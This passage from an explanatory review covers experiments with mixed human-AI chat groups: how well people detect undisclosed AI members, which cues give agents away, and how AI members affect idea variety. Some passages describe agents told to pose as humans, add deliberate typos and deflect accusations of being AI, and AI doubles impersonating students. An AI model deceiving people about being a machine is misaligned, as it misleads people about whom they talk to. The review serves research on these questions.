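# How Groups Behave When Some Members Are AI Agents: Ideas, Consensus and Deliberation

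## What is a mixed group of humans and AI agents, and how is it studied?

A mixed group is a group in which at least one human and at least one AI agent discuss, invent or decide something together. Most experiments on such groups date from 2025 and 2026. In a typical session, three participants with the screen names Kevin, Stuart and Bob enter a chat window with a ten-minute timer. They read about a crash landing in a remote and extremely cold place, and have to discuss how to rank salvaged items by their importance for survival. Kevin and Bob are people who signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Stuart is a language model, which Kevin and Bob learn only after the session.

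Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, ran sessions of this kind with 905 people in 572 groups of three. An agent in Stuart's position is an AI member, which takes part as an ordinary participant with no special role. It is undisclosed if nobody has told the people in the group that it is a machine. An AI facilitator has a separate, openly stated job, such as summarising the discussion or prompting quiet members.

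Researchers also use the broader term "human-AI team", which covers more than group discussion. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers under that label into five types of team. In one study they cite, a human and an AI check faces at the entrance to a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI carry out an aerial photography mission. Hughes and Habli question whether findings carry over from one type to another, so results from teams that hardly talk may not apply to group discussion.

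Researchers were planting members in groups long before language models existed. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after others in the room had called out the same wrong answer. The others were confederates, people who pose as participants and follow the experimenter's instructions. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report that Asch used six to eight confederates at a time and that his 123 real participants erred on 36.8% of the trials in which the confederates did. Their own repetition in Switzerland, with five confederates per group, gave 33%. *Manufacturing Pessimism* emphasises instead that roughly two thirds of the answers in Asch's experiment stayed independent. Once experiments moved online, software could take over some of the confederates' work. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally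 noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, had 4,000 people play a colour coordination game in 230 networks of 20, and sometimes added three simple bots. Bots that behaved slightly at random and sat in central positions sped up the median solution time by 55.6%. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, used bots that intervened in people's choice of partners, and cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. None of these bots could hold a conversation. Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans*, tested whether language models could serve as confederates by placing three of them with three students in hour-long games of persuasion about the best diet.

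### How an AI member is built

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it receives. It becomes an agent when other software repeatedly gives it information about its surroundings and acts on its output. To act as a member of a group chat, the agent needs access to the conversation, a rule for when to speak, a delay before its messages appear, and a persona.

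How a conversation is presented to an AI agent can affect its replies. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source platform on which researchers can run experiments with mixed groups without writing code. Early agents on the platform often reacted to old messages and missed recent ones, so the model now receives a transcript that gives the speaker and time of every message. Agents with animal pseudonyms such as "Anonymous Bear" also occasionally made puns, so the default instructions now tell them to ignore the meaning of their names.

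Deciding when to speak is harder for a model in a group chat than in a one-to-one chat, where it answers when the user has finished. Every message in a group chat is complete as soon as it appears, so the agent has no end of a turn to detect and has to keep deciding whether to contribute at all (*Beyond What to Say*, 2026). *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) distinguishes agents that have their own turn, answer only when someone mentions them, post at fixed intervals, or step in on their own initiative. Yan and colleagues tried several such schemes before settling on a partly random one. Their agent checks the chat about every 25 seconds and posts at half of those checks, or roughly a dozen times in ten minutes, but it may not post more than three messages in a row.

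In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) built a more responsive version for Mafia, a party game in which players try to vote out secret villains. The agent calls the model once to decide whether to post and a second time to write the message. The instructions for the first call encourage the agent to speak if it has sent less than an equal share of the messages, and to listen if it has sent more.

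Models also write much faster than people type. On Deliberate Lab, Qian and colleagues found that fast models began to dominate the conversation, and they added a setting that simulates typing speed. Eckhaus and colleagues delayed each message by one second per word.

The persona is a set of written instructions about an agent's manner. In the survival experiment, supportive agents encouraged the others and worked towards consensus, while contrarian agents questioned assumptions and dissented. Yan and colleagues kept the agents' knowledge of the task the same, so a difference between the two kinds of group should mostly reflect manner. The comparison with all-human groups is harder to interpret. Both kinds of agent wrote longer messages than the people did, so this comparison on its own cannot separate the effect of tone from the effect of the amount of text.

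### What experimenters vary

Experiments, and the conditions within them, differ in the share of AI members, the persona or role those members have, and what the humans know about them.

In groups of three, the share of agents can only be none, one third or two thirds. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used groups of 24 and five shares from 0 to 75%. Its mixed groups ranged from three agents with 21 people to 18 agents with six people. Because group size is fixed, each added agent replaces a person. Someone who chats with two agents in a group of three has no other people to talk to, so this design cannot separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of removing people.

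An AI agent's role depends partly on the software. On Deliberate Lab, an agent participant goes through the whole experiment as a human would, including the surveys, while a mediator takes part in a single stage, such as the chat. An experimenter can also give the AI members of one group different personas. In the study by Yan and colleagues, some groups had two supportive agents, some had two contrarian agents, and some had one of each.

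Studies differ in what people know about the AI's involvement. Participants in the survival experiment learned of it only at the debriefing. Eckhaus and colleagues told their players that one of them was an AI but not which one. When the AI is a facilitator, people usually know from the start. To isolate the effect of knowing, an experimenter has to vary only what people are told. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* describes such a design, in which participants in a game were randomly assigned to see their opponents labelled "Bots" or "Players".

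Usually, each person does the task alone, joins the group discussion, then does the same task alone again. The person's gain is the last score minus the first. Part of the gain may come from having a second try, so it is informative only when compared with the gain of people from all-human groups. After the task, participants fill in questionnaires and make an identity judgment, saying whether they think each teammate was a human or an AI. Asking this earlier would create the suspicion that the researchers want to measure.

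### The tasks

The survival ranking has a known best answer, a ranking made by experts. A participant's error score is the distance between their list and the experts' list.

Creative tasks have no such key. Yan and colleagues asked people to come up with a movie plot, and two raters who did not know which groups contained agents scored the plots for originality, elaboration and coherence. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, used a computer instead of raters. Their players look for a hidden word, such as "compass", and the computer scores each guess by how close it is in meaning to that word. After ten guesses, the best one passes to the next player, who may be a person or an agent. The scoring is objective, but the task has a target, unlike inventing a plot.

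The standard example of an ethical dilemma is a self-driving car that must endanger either its passenger or several pedestrians. Yan and colleagues used a version in which participants could also favour leaving the choice to chance. No answer counts as correct, so the raters scored the reasoning, for instance whether a person considered more than one perspective.

In a convention game, members try to settle on a shared way of describing or doing something. Chen and colleagues showed all 24 members the same tangram, an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the members met in random pairs, described the figure independently, and then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. "A sitting rabbit" and "two triangles and a square" are equally good descriptions, so what matters is whether the group ends up using the same one, and whose it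 was.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) uses a hidden-profile task in which five people choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. There are ten facts about each city, and a good fact counts +1, a bad one −1 and a neutral one 0. When all the facts are counted, Eldoron scores 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member sees only some of the facts, and the experimenters distributed them so that Myloria looks best to every member. If the group voted before the discussion, all five would therefore choose Myloria over the better option, Eldoron. They can discover that Eldoron is best only by pooling their facts, which groups do badly. Members bring up facts that several of them already hold more often than private ones, and they tend to mention facts that support the option they already like.

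### What counts as an outcome

An experiment can measure the group outcome (what the group produces or decides), how the discussion went, or what each person thinks and can do afterwards. For the group outcome, Alsobay and colleagues look at the city the group picks, and Chen and colleagues look at consensus strength, the average similarity of the members' final descriptions. Measures of the discussion include the number of facts that members share and ratings of discussion quality. In the survival experiment, these ratings cover how well members share ideas, engage with others and move towards a synthesis. Individual outcomes include the gain on the task and answers to questionnaires, for example on psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up or make a mistake without being punished.

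Results on these measures often differ. In the city task, an AI facilitator got groups to share more information, but Alsobay and colleagues found no significant change in the decision. Sharing more information can still lead to better decisions: in a hiring task of the same hidden-profile kind, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that a facilitator raised the rate of correct consensus from 32.6% to 56.5% across 138 groups. Chen and colleagues found strong consensus in the group with the most agents, though its human members agreed less with the final description. In the survival task, people who had worked with one contrarian agent gained more than people from all-human groups, even though contrarian agents lowered discussion quality overall. That experiment did not analyse a joint ranking by the group, so its results concern the conversation and the individuals, and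 do not show whether groups decided better or worse.

Randomisation means assigning participants to conditions by chance, so that the conditions should differ systematically only in what the experimenter changed. It is not always complete. Flamino and colleagues call their assignment random, but they ran an all-human game whenever six students had registered for a time slot, until they had ten such games. The type of game therefore depended partly on turnout. A control group goes through the same procedure without the thing being tested, like the 70 groups that chose a city with no facilitator.

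A standardised effect size is the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the scores. It lets researchers compare results measured in different ways, such as by questionnaire or ranking error. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. Yan and colleagues estimate that one supportive agent raised discussion quality by 0.59 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.92, which is consistent with a modest or a large improvement. These intervals have to account for the influence group members have on each other, because it means that 905 participants provide less information than 905 independent observations.

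In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the same three-person design and asked 786 participants which of their teammates were machines. Participants scored 0.12 on d′, a measure of how well people tell two kinds of thing apart, where 0 means chance. The interval, from −0.01 to 0.26, includes zero, so the data do not rule out that participants did no better than chance.

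## Can people tell which members are machines?

People can barely tell an AI member from a human one in a ten-minute text chat that gives them no reason for suspicion. The most detailed evidence comes from a 2026 paper by Yan and colleagues, in which 786 participants in 471 groups judged whether each of their teammates was a human or an AI, for a total of 1,572 judgments. Participants could also answer "not sure", and they wrote a short reason for each answer.

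| Teammate | Judged AI | Judged human | Not sure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 217 (31.7%) | 358 (52.3%) | 110 (16.1%) | 685 |
| Human | 245 (27.6%) | 495 (55.8%) | 147 (16.6%) | 887 |

Participants called 31.7% of the machines AI, but they also called 27.6% of the humans AI. Their ability to tell the two apart has to be judged by the difference, about four percentage points, because someone who calls a third of their teammates AI at random will catch about a third of the machines.

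### From two percentages to d′

d′ expresses that difference in a way that does not depend on how readily people answer "AI". Suppose that every teammate gives some impression of being machine-like, that these impressions vary along a bell curve, and that a participant answers "AI" when the impression passes a certain cut-off. If machines give a stronger impression on average, their curve lies further along the scale than the curve for humans. d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations.

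The top 31.7% of a bell curve begins 0.477 standard deviations above its peak, so the cut-off lies 0.477 above the peak for machines. The top 27.6% begins 0.594 above the peak, so the same cut-off lies 0.594 above the peak for humans. The distance between the peaks is the difference:

d′ = 0.594 − 0.477 = 0.117

The 95% confidence interval for d′ runs from −0.007 to 0.257. On the same assumptions, d′ also gives the chance that a participant who compares one AI with one human will find the AI more machine-like. Guessing would give 50%. A d′ of 0.117 corresponds to 53%, and the top of the interval to only 57%.

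Yan and colleagues write that they left out the "not sure" answers, but they calculated their percentages from all 685 and 887 judgments, including those answers. Leaving them out gives 37.7% and 33.1%, and d′ is still about 0.12. The interval is probably a little too narrow, because they treated all judgments as independent even though each person made two.

The fairest comparison comes from groups of two humans and one AI, where each participant judged one human and one AI from the same conversation. In these groups, d′ was 0.02 when the AI was contrarian and −0.07 when it was supportive. The slightly positive overall figure must come partly from people who chatted with two AI members. They called their teammates AI somewhat more often, but had no other human in the chat to compare them with.

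The task made no reliable difference either. d′ was 0.22 for the movie plot, 0.15 for the survival ranking and −0.02 for the self-driving car, and all three intervals include zero. Detection also did not vary reliably with personality, gender, age, education, employment or region. Its correlation with AI literacy test scores was 0.075, also compatible with zero.

Yan and colleagues conclude from this that the poor average does not hide a minority of good detectors. Two judgments per person are too few to show that. For someone who judged one human and one AI, their formula can give only three scores, about −1.35, 0 or 1.35, so it cannot separate a skilled participant from a lucky one. An experiment by Jones and Bergen, described in *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), provides better evidence. It had 284 participants and eight five-minute rounds. In each round, an interrogator chatted with a human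 and an AI side by side and decided which was the human. Accuracy showed no consistent relationship with age, self-reported knowledge of language models or frequency of chatbot use.

Yan and colleagues found some evidence that people did notice a difference. On a seven-point scale of humanness, participants rated AI members 5.10 on average and humans 5.40, a gap that chance alone would very rarely produce. The gap is about 0.18 standard deviations, which is within the interval for d′. People can express a faint doubt on a seven-point scale that they can't express when they have to choose between "human" and "AI".

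### What gave the AI members away

The paper's main claim is that the chats contained plenty of information about who was a machine, but people failed to use it. To show this, Yan and colleagues calculated ten measures for every member. Seven came from a program that counts words of different types, two measured how quickly the member replied, and one measured how varied their vocabulary was. The researchers then trained a statistical model to weigh these measures using some of the groups, and tested whether it could identify the AI members in others.

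In 149 groups of two humans and one AI, the model correctly identified the AI 95.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Without the two timing measures, its accuracy was 96.6%, so the wording alone was enough to identify the AI. When the model compared a randomly chosen AI member with a randomly chosen human, it rated the AI as more likely to be a machine about 98% of the time. The comparable figure for the participants, derived from d′, is 53%.

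Casual, conversational language best distinguished the AI members from the humans, and the AI members used more of it. With the other measures held equal, an increase of one standard deviation in such language multiplied the odds that a member was an AI by about 11. A similar increase in positive tone tripled the odds, and greater variety of vocabulary raised them by nearly half. AI members also used fewer function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "it". The order of importance is less certain than the overall result, because when Yan and colleagues compared members only within their own group, tone had a much larger effect and vocabulary no longer had a reliable one.

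The agents' instructions probably explain their casual language. The agents had to write informally in at least 90% of cases, make minor spelling or grammar mistakes about 30% of the time, and keep each message under about 20 words. If someone accused an agent of being an AI, it was supposed to deflect with something like "lol, nope, just me here". The agents seem to have written more casually than people do when they chat with strangers and have no such quota to meet.

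The more conversational a teammate's language was, the less likely participants were to call that teammate an AI, even though conversational language was more typical of the AI agents. Participants were also more suspicious of quick replies, but reply speed did not reliably distinguish machines from humans in the mixed groups. The agents checked the chat only at intervals, so there was no reason to expect them to reply faster.

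The reasons participants wrote down are consistent with this. "Fast" was the most distinctive word in their reasons for calling a member AI, both when they were right and when the member was human. "Repeating" and "script" were typical of reasons for mistaking a human for an AI, while "slang" and "emotions" were typical of reasons for mistaking an AI for a human. Yan and colleagues infer that people relied on speed, fluency and whether a teammate seemed scripted.

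That inference is weaker than the finding about the classifier. A model predicting the participants' answers from the same ten measures did hardly better than chance, so reply speed and casual language can account for only a small part of what people decided. Participants also wrote their reasons after answering, in about 12 words on average, so some may be justifications for a guess. It is fairly clear that participants did not use the informative cues, but much less clear what they used instead.

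The comparison between people and the classifier is also uneven. The classifier learned from many examples labeled with the right answer, and in the test where it picked one member per group, it relied on each group having exactly one AI. Participants had no examples and did not know there was anything to detect. All the agents followed one of two sets of instructions, so the 95% result may not hold for agents with other instructions.

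### The Balanced Detection Index

The 2025 paper by Yan and colleagues reports that participants correctly identified 30.8% of AI members and 55.8% of humans. The two papers evidently draw on the same experiment, so these results should not be counted as independent confirmation. Both papers give identical counts for judgments of human teammates (245 AI, 495 human and 147 not sure). The 2026 paper has 85 fewer participants and 170 fewer judgments of AI members, exactly two per missing person, as expected if it left out the people who chatted with one supportive and one contrarian agent.

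The 2025 paper combines the two rates in a Balanced Detection Index:

index = share of AI members correctly identified + share of humans correctly identified − 1

Yan and colleagues describe a score of 1 as perfect, 0 as chance and −1 as systematic misclassification. They count "not sure" as an error because otherwise someone who answered only in the easy cases would look more perceptive than they are. But this moves the score that corresponds to chance away from 0.

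Suppose a participant ignores the chat and answers at random, saying "AI" 30% of the time, "human" 53% and "not sure" 17%. On average, this person will correctly identify 30% of the machines and 53% of the humans, so the index is 0.30 + 0.53 − 1 = −0.17. A random guesser's expected score is always minus the share of "not sure" answers, so it is zero only if the guesser never answers "not sure".

Participants were slightly better than guessing, which agrees with the small positive d′. The two overall rates in the paper give 0.308 + 0.558 − 1 = −0.134. Participants chose "not sure" in 16.7% of their judgments, and someone who did the same but guessed the rest at random would score −0.167. The negative score would suggest that people systematically took machines for humans and humans for machines only if the chance level were zero.

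Individual scores also mix the ability to detect machines with willingness to admit doubt and with the make-up of the group. The formula adds 0.5 to each number of correct answers and 1 to each total, so that the index works even for people who had no AI teammate or no human one. As a result, a participant with one human and one AI teammate who answers "not sure" twice gets 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.5, the same as someone who gets both wrong. Two correct answers give 0.5, whereas the best possible score in an all-human group is 0.33. This matters when researchers use the index to adjust other results for detection.

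### Humans taken for machines

In the 2026 data, participants answered "AI" 462 times, and the teammate was human in 245 of those cases (53%). Humans made up 56% of all teammates, so being called an AI was almost no evidence of being one. The answer "human" was right 58% of the time, so it was hardly more informative.

Yan and colleagues found no reliable difference between all-human and mixed groups in how often people mistook a human for an AI. Speed and repetition were common reasons for suspicion, so people who type quickly or repeat themselves may be more likely to be mistaken for one.

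The 27.6% figure probably overstates how often people in ordinary chats spontaneously suspect a human teammate of being a machine. The question listed "AI" as a possible answer, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that asking it may have raised suspicion. A participant who had never thought about it during the chat could still remember a quick reply and choose "AI".

### Warnings, practice and longer acquaintance

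According to truth-default theory, people presume that others are honest until something makes them suspicious. Yan and colleagues argue that people similarly presume that others are human, as the participants did. They caution that their results may not apply to people who have been warned, or to settings with voice, video or lasting identities.

A small experiment in which participants were warned about machines gave a very different result. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people joined four-member chat rooms for three minutes at a time, without knowing how many of the others were machines. Afterwards they had to pick out the humans. The reported accuracy is 72.1%.

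This figure is hard to interpret. The paper states that an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else, which random guessing would achieve one time in eight. But it also reports that participants recognised 65.8% of the humans and that half of the members they labelled human were machines. These numbers are easier to reconcile if each member was scored separately. In that case, about 28% of the members judged were human, so someone who called everybody a machine would also have been right 72% of the time. The same figures still imply a d′ of about 1.1, much better than the participants in Yan and colleagues' study achieved.

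The warning may have helped, but the agents were also much easier to spot. Di Maio and colleagues used fairly small, freely available models. The humans averaged 5.3 words per message, while the agents' messages were more than three times as long and came about three and a half times as often. The humans also made about twice as many spelling mistakes. Message length cannot fully explain the results, since accuracy stayed between 64% and 74% across models that wrote very different amounts. Most participants had a background in computing, which may also have helped.

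Other experiments suggest that even people who have been warned can fail to identify an agent with a convincing persona. The interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiment knew that exactly one of their two partners was a machine. They still judged some models to be human at least as often as they did the actual humans, according to Di Maio and colleagues, when those models were instructed to play a specific human-like character. Di Maio and colleagues also cite an online game by Jannai and colleagues (2023), in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human or a bot. The guesses were right 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. Both studies used one partner per conversation, so they lacked the distractions of a group, and the game used models that are now old.

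People may be better at identifying machines when they have more time. In *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), interrogators with no time limit identified ChatGPT-4 as the machine in nine of ten tests. Someone guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time. But the tests used a single older model and again took place outside a group chat, so they are weak evidence that ten minutes was too short for the participants in Yan and colleagues' study.

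The evidence on whether practice improves detection is mixed. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* notes that detection became worse over time in Jones and Bergen's experiment. Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI Impostors*, found that detection improved among middle-school students who played a game in groups of three to five. Each player had an AI double that claimed to be them, used their name and hobbies, and imitated their writing style. After each 100-second round of chat, the students voted on whom to eliminate as a machine.

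The students became more accurate with repeated play, even though the doubles received more personal information on the second day. At first they looked mainly at language. Later they relied more on what they knew about one another and on things that a program without a body or shared surroundings would get wrong. Three strangers called Kevin, Stuart and Bob would not have this knowledge of one another. The game also made detection easier in some respects, since the students knew that half the members were machines and could easily recognise their own doubles. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice at spotting machines and how much from growing familiarity with the game and the other players.

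Colleagues who have worked together for years would probably be better than strangers at spotting an AI, because they can ask about things only the real person would know. An AI with enough information about that person can weaken this advantage. Schumacher and colleagues cite an experiment by Shi and colleagues (2025) in which close friends and family failed 44% of the time to identify an AI trained to imitate particular individuals in chat. Impersonating someone people already know is harder for an AI than passing as a stranger. None of these experiments used speech, so it remains unclear how well people would detect an AI member in a voice call.

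## Do AI members change the ideas a group comes up with?

AI members can help a group find good ideas sooner, but copies of the same model tend to suggest the same ideas to every group. Whether AI members improve a group's ideas therefore depends on the measure. Researchers count the ideas, rate their quality, and measure how much they vary within one group or across many.

Suppose ten groups of three people look for ways to raise money for a school. Each group thinks of four ideas, and no two groups think of the same one, for a total of 40. Then a copy of the same model replaces one person in each group. The two remaining people think of two ideas between them, and the AI member adds a quiz night, a sponsored walk, a cake sale and a second-hand book sale. Each group now has six different ideas instead of four. If raters give the AI's ideas 7 out of 10 and the people's ideas 5, average quality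 rises from 5 to 6.3. But the AI member makes the same four suggestions in every group, so the ten groups together have only 24 different ideas, 20 from people and four from the model. Neither the members of a group nor an experimenter who looks at one group at a time would notice this loss.

Most researchers measure how varied ideas are by turning each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists usually lies between 0, for unrelated texts, and 1, for identical ones. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) shows how wording can distort this measure. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because it had given both sensors, tracking and an app. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37.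 Deng and colleagues therefore sorted ideas into categories, such as the need a product meets and the form it takes. They still found a gap in variety between people and models, but embeddings made it look two to three times as large.

### The search for a hidden word

Li and colleagues compared people, agents and mixed groups in their word-guessing game, in which each player's best guess becomes the next player's hint. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and there were roughly 200 games of each kind. In the all-human games, 210 people played in chains, with a different person in each round, and another 179 people played all ten rounds alone. Agents running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also played games without people. In the mixed games, which involved 114 people, each round was randomly assigned to a person or an agent, so a typical game had about five of each.

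The experimenters did not tell players that some guesses might come from a machine. Players saw only a word and its score, so they had very little evidence of where a guess came from.

An exact guess would have scored about 202 points. The best guess in each round averaged 87.8 in the mixed games and 65.3 in the games with only agents. The all-human chains also scored significantly lower than the mixed groups, but only because they improved more slowly. By the third round, the mixed groups were ahead of the agents and of the people playing alone. The all-human chains improved sharply around rounds seven and eight and caught up with the mixed groups in the last two rounds. Agents on their own hardly improved after round five.

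The agents got stuck because they kept guessing words close to the hint. They did so in 99% of rounds, however poor the hint was, while people tended to move away from a poor hint and stay near a good one. Only 37% of the agents' guesses in a game were distinct words, compared with 58% in mixed games and 86% for people playing alone.

Agents used a wider range of words in mixed games than on their own, and their scores were 0.62 standard deviations higher. People also guessed a wider range of words than in all-human chains. The paper's introduction describes them as doing slightly better, but their scores differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is well within chance. If people scored about the same in both settings, the mixed groups' lead must have come mostly from the rounds that agents played. This is probably because an agent that searches close to its hint does well once a person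 has found a promising area. The agents had the same instructions throughout, so better hints may explain much of what Li and colleagues describe as adaptation.

Part of the benefit came from combining different kinds of player, whether or not any were human. Games that mixed Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 72.8, compared with 65.3 and 64.1 for games that used only one of the models. Neither making the agents' guesses more random nor giving them the full history of earlier guesses raised their scores.

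Much of this may not carry over to open-ended ideas. Staying close to a good hint helps when all the good guesses lie near one word. Good movie plots or products can be very different from one another, and a group that settles near the first decent one may never find the others. Twenty groups looking for the word "compass" should all find it, but if twenty groups invent the same movie plot, most of their effort is wasted. The game is good evidence that mixed groups can search faster, but it can't show whether AI members reduce variety across groups. The players also didn't talk to each other, so they could not explain, combine or criticise ideas.

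### Why copies of one model repeat each other

Product ideas show the risk more directly. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 ideas from GPT-4 with 200 that MBA students had in 2021, before chatbots were common. Each idea was for a product for college students that would cost no more than $50. From potential customers' answers, the researchers estimated an average purchase probability of 40% for the students' ideas and 46% for GPT-4's, or 49% when GPT-4 was given examples of earlier successful ideas. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas, but raters found its ideas slightly less novel on average.

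GPT-4's ideas were also much more alike than the students'. The average similarity between two ideas was 0.22 for the students and over 0.41 for GPT-4. At least 80% of that gap remained after a model rephrased all 400 ideas, so wording explains little of it.

Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to how knowledge is spread. Each person knows a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, so a birdwatcher might suggest a hiking app that follows migration routes. A language model merges what it learns from the writing of millions of people, and every copy draws on the same merged knowledge. Later training makes the copies' ideas even more alike, because it rewards the answers that human raters prefer on average.

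Their experiment supports this account. They asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o to suggest ten fitness products each, and sorted the ideas by area of fitness, psychological need and type of product. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of these categories, while GPT-4o's covered only 89. Yet a single session of GPT-4o added new categories as quickly as a single person did, at about one per idea. The narrowness shows only when one compares sessions, so an AI member may seem as inventive as anyone else in its group.

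People's first ideas were already more varied than the models'. In samples of ten participants, people's first ideas covered 14.3 categories on average, GPT-4o's covered 8.7, and those of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol covered 4.2. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories, so separate copies of GPT-5.6 Sol started with nearly the same idea.

Terwiesch and colleagues conclude, on the contrary, that newer models tend to produce more varied ideas. But the newest model they tested dates from February 2025, and the improvement was uneven. OpenAI's o3-mini, released a month earlier, repeatedly suggested desk organisers. They also asked each model for batches of 100 ideas, in which it could avoid repeating itself. A model could get better at varying its ideas within a batch while its copies still began with the same idea. When they asked GPT-4o for a single idea in each of many separate sessions,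 variety fell sharply. AI members in different groups are in a similar position because they cannot see what the other copies have suggested.

### Which remedies work

The table gives the variety of 100 ideas from GPT-4o under different instructions, measured as 1 minus the average similarity.

| Source of the ideas | Variety |
|---|---|
| Students, without AI | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o with randomly generated user backgrounds | 0.757 |
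| GPT-4o solving problems that students had chosen | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o drafting short ideas, then revising them to differ | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o without special instructions | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o making each idea bolder, twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o giving one idea per separate session | 0.452 |

The successful methods mostly gave the model different starting points, such as the background of a nursing student who works night shifts or a requirement that the product fold flat to fit in an envelope. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because the model kept making the same kinds of change, such as adding a scent. Pooling ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763, about the same as using random backgrounds.

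Deng and colleagues also found that giving GPT-4o a background helped, and that ordinary backgrounds worked better than those of famous fitness entrepreneurs. With backgrounds such as "a retired politician who has successfully campaigned for library funding", GPT-4o matched the human total of 208 combinations. But each session then stayed closer to its own theme. Having GPT-4o draft short ideas and then revise them to be more distinct reduced this effect. With both methods, 83 GPT-4o sessions covered 240 combinations, compared with 196 for 83 people. A similar drafting procedure did not help human participants, who covered 184.

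The supportive and contrarian personas of Yan and colleagues vary an agent's manner but not its background. Agents that differ only in how agreeable they are may still draw on the same few ideas. Giving the AI member of each mixed group a different background, or using models from several companies, would probably help, but neither study of product ideas tried this in a live group.

### What people do with a model's ideas

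A group's ideas also depend on what people think of after seeing AI suggestions. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) tested this with 844 volunteers, who suggested unusual uses for everyday things such as a shoe or a bottle. Before answering, they ranked a set of example ideas, which included none, a few or many from ChatGPT, depending on the condition. The human examples came from the most recent participants in the same condition, so ideas passed along chains of 20 people.

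People who saw many AI ideas produced modestly more varied ideas than people who saw none. In the chains without AI, ideas became more alike over time because people picked up themes from those before them. This did not happen in the chains with many AI ideas. Seeing only a few AI ideas had little or no effect. Individual ideas, scored by a computer model, did not differ in originality between conditions.

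Ashkinaze and colleagues measured only the ideas that people submitted, so their result is compatible with the finding that models repeat themselves. ChatGPT's suggestions can resemble one another and still lead people away from what earlier participants wrote. In the fundraising example, the cake sale might remind somebody of an auction they would not otherwise have thought of. Whether an AI member reduces variety overall depends on how many ideas it prompts from other members and how many of its own the group keeps.

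Labelling the AI ideas made no overall difference to originality or variety. But all participants had read beforehand that they would see some ideas from AI, so the unlabelled condition is not the same as having an undisclosed AI member.

The balance may also shift over time. Li and colleagues describe a creative-writing experiment by Shiiku and colleagues (2025) in which people and agents formed networks. The agents did better at first, but their texts became less varied. Mixed networks started out worse but gradually improved, and ended with a better balance of quality and variety.

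### Brainstorming with a partner who may be a machine

People may hold ideas back in a conversation because they worry about what their partner will think. Hwang and Won (2021), in *IdeaBot*, tested whether believing the partner is a machine makes a difference. Participants chatted for ten minutes about ways to save water and energy with either a research assistant or a simple scripted chatbot, both of which could offer the same ten common ideas.

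In the first of three experiments, the descriptions were true. People came up with 6.9 ideas on average with the chatbot and 3.6 with the assistant. The other two experiments kept the partner the same and varied only the description:

| Actual partner | Described as a chatbot | Described as a human |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant (68 participants) | 5.3 ideas | 2.7 ideas |
| Chatbot (54 participants) | 6.0 ideas | 3.2 ideas |

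Describing the partner as a chatbot roughly doubled the number of ideas people came up with, while whether it actually was one seems to have mattered little. A chatbot described as a human corresponds to an undisclosed AI member, and people came up with about as many ideas with it as with a real person described as human. The extra ideas may therefore disappear when people don't know that their partner is a machine.

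The size of the effect is uncertain. Hwang and Won report identical test statistics for the main outcomes of the two experiments with false descriptions. This is almost certainly a mistake, so the averages are more informative than the reported significance. Hwang and Won removed people who had seen through a false description, so the groups they compared were no longer fully random. Chatting with a bot was also more of a novelty in 2021 than it is now.

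Less fear of judgment is a plausible explanation. *Electronic Brainstorming With a Chatbot Partner* cites an experiment by Gozzo and de Rooij (2021) in which people worried less about being judged when a scripted partner was presented as an AI. In *IdeaBot*, however, people were clearly less concerned about the partner's feedback in only one of the three experiments, the one in which everybody talked to the research assistant.

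An AI can also reduce the number of ideas people contribute. *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (2025) compared brainstorming in groups of three with and without an additional AI. People produced significantly fewer ideas of their own when the AI took part, but the quality of the ideas did not change significantly. With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate change in quality.

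There is little direct evidence on how undisclosed AI members affect open-ended group brainstorming. Yan and colleagues' movie-plot task comes closest, but its ratings do not show whether different groups came up with similar plots. The product-idea studies measured whether ideas became more similar, but did not include a group discussion. *IdeaBot* used pairs and a chatbot that could not respond flexibly.

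### How AI members change the arguments

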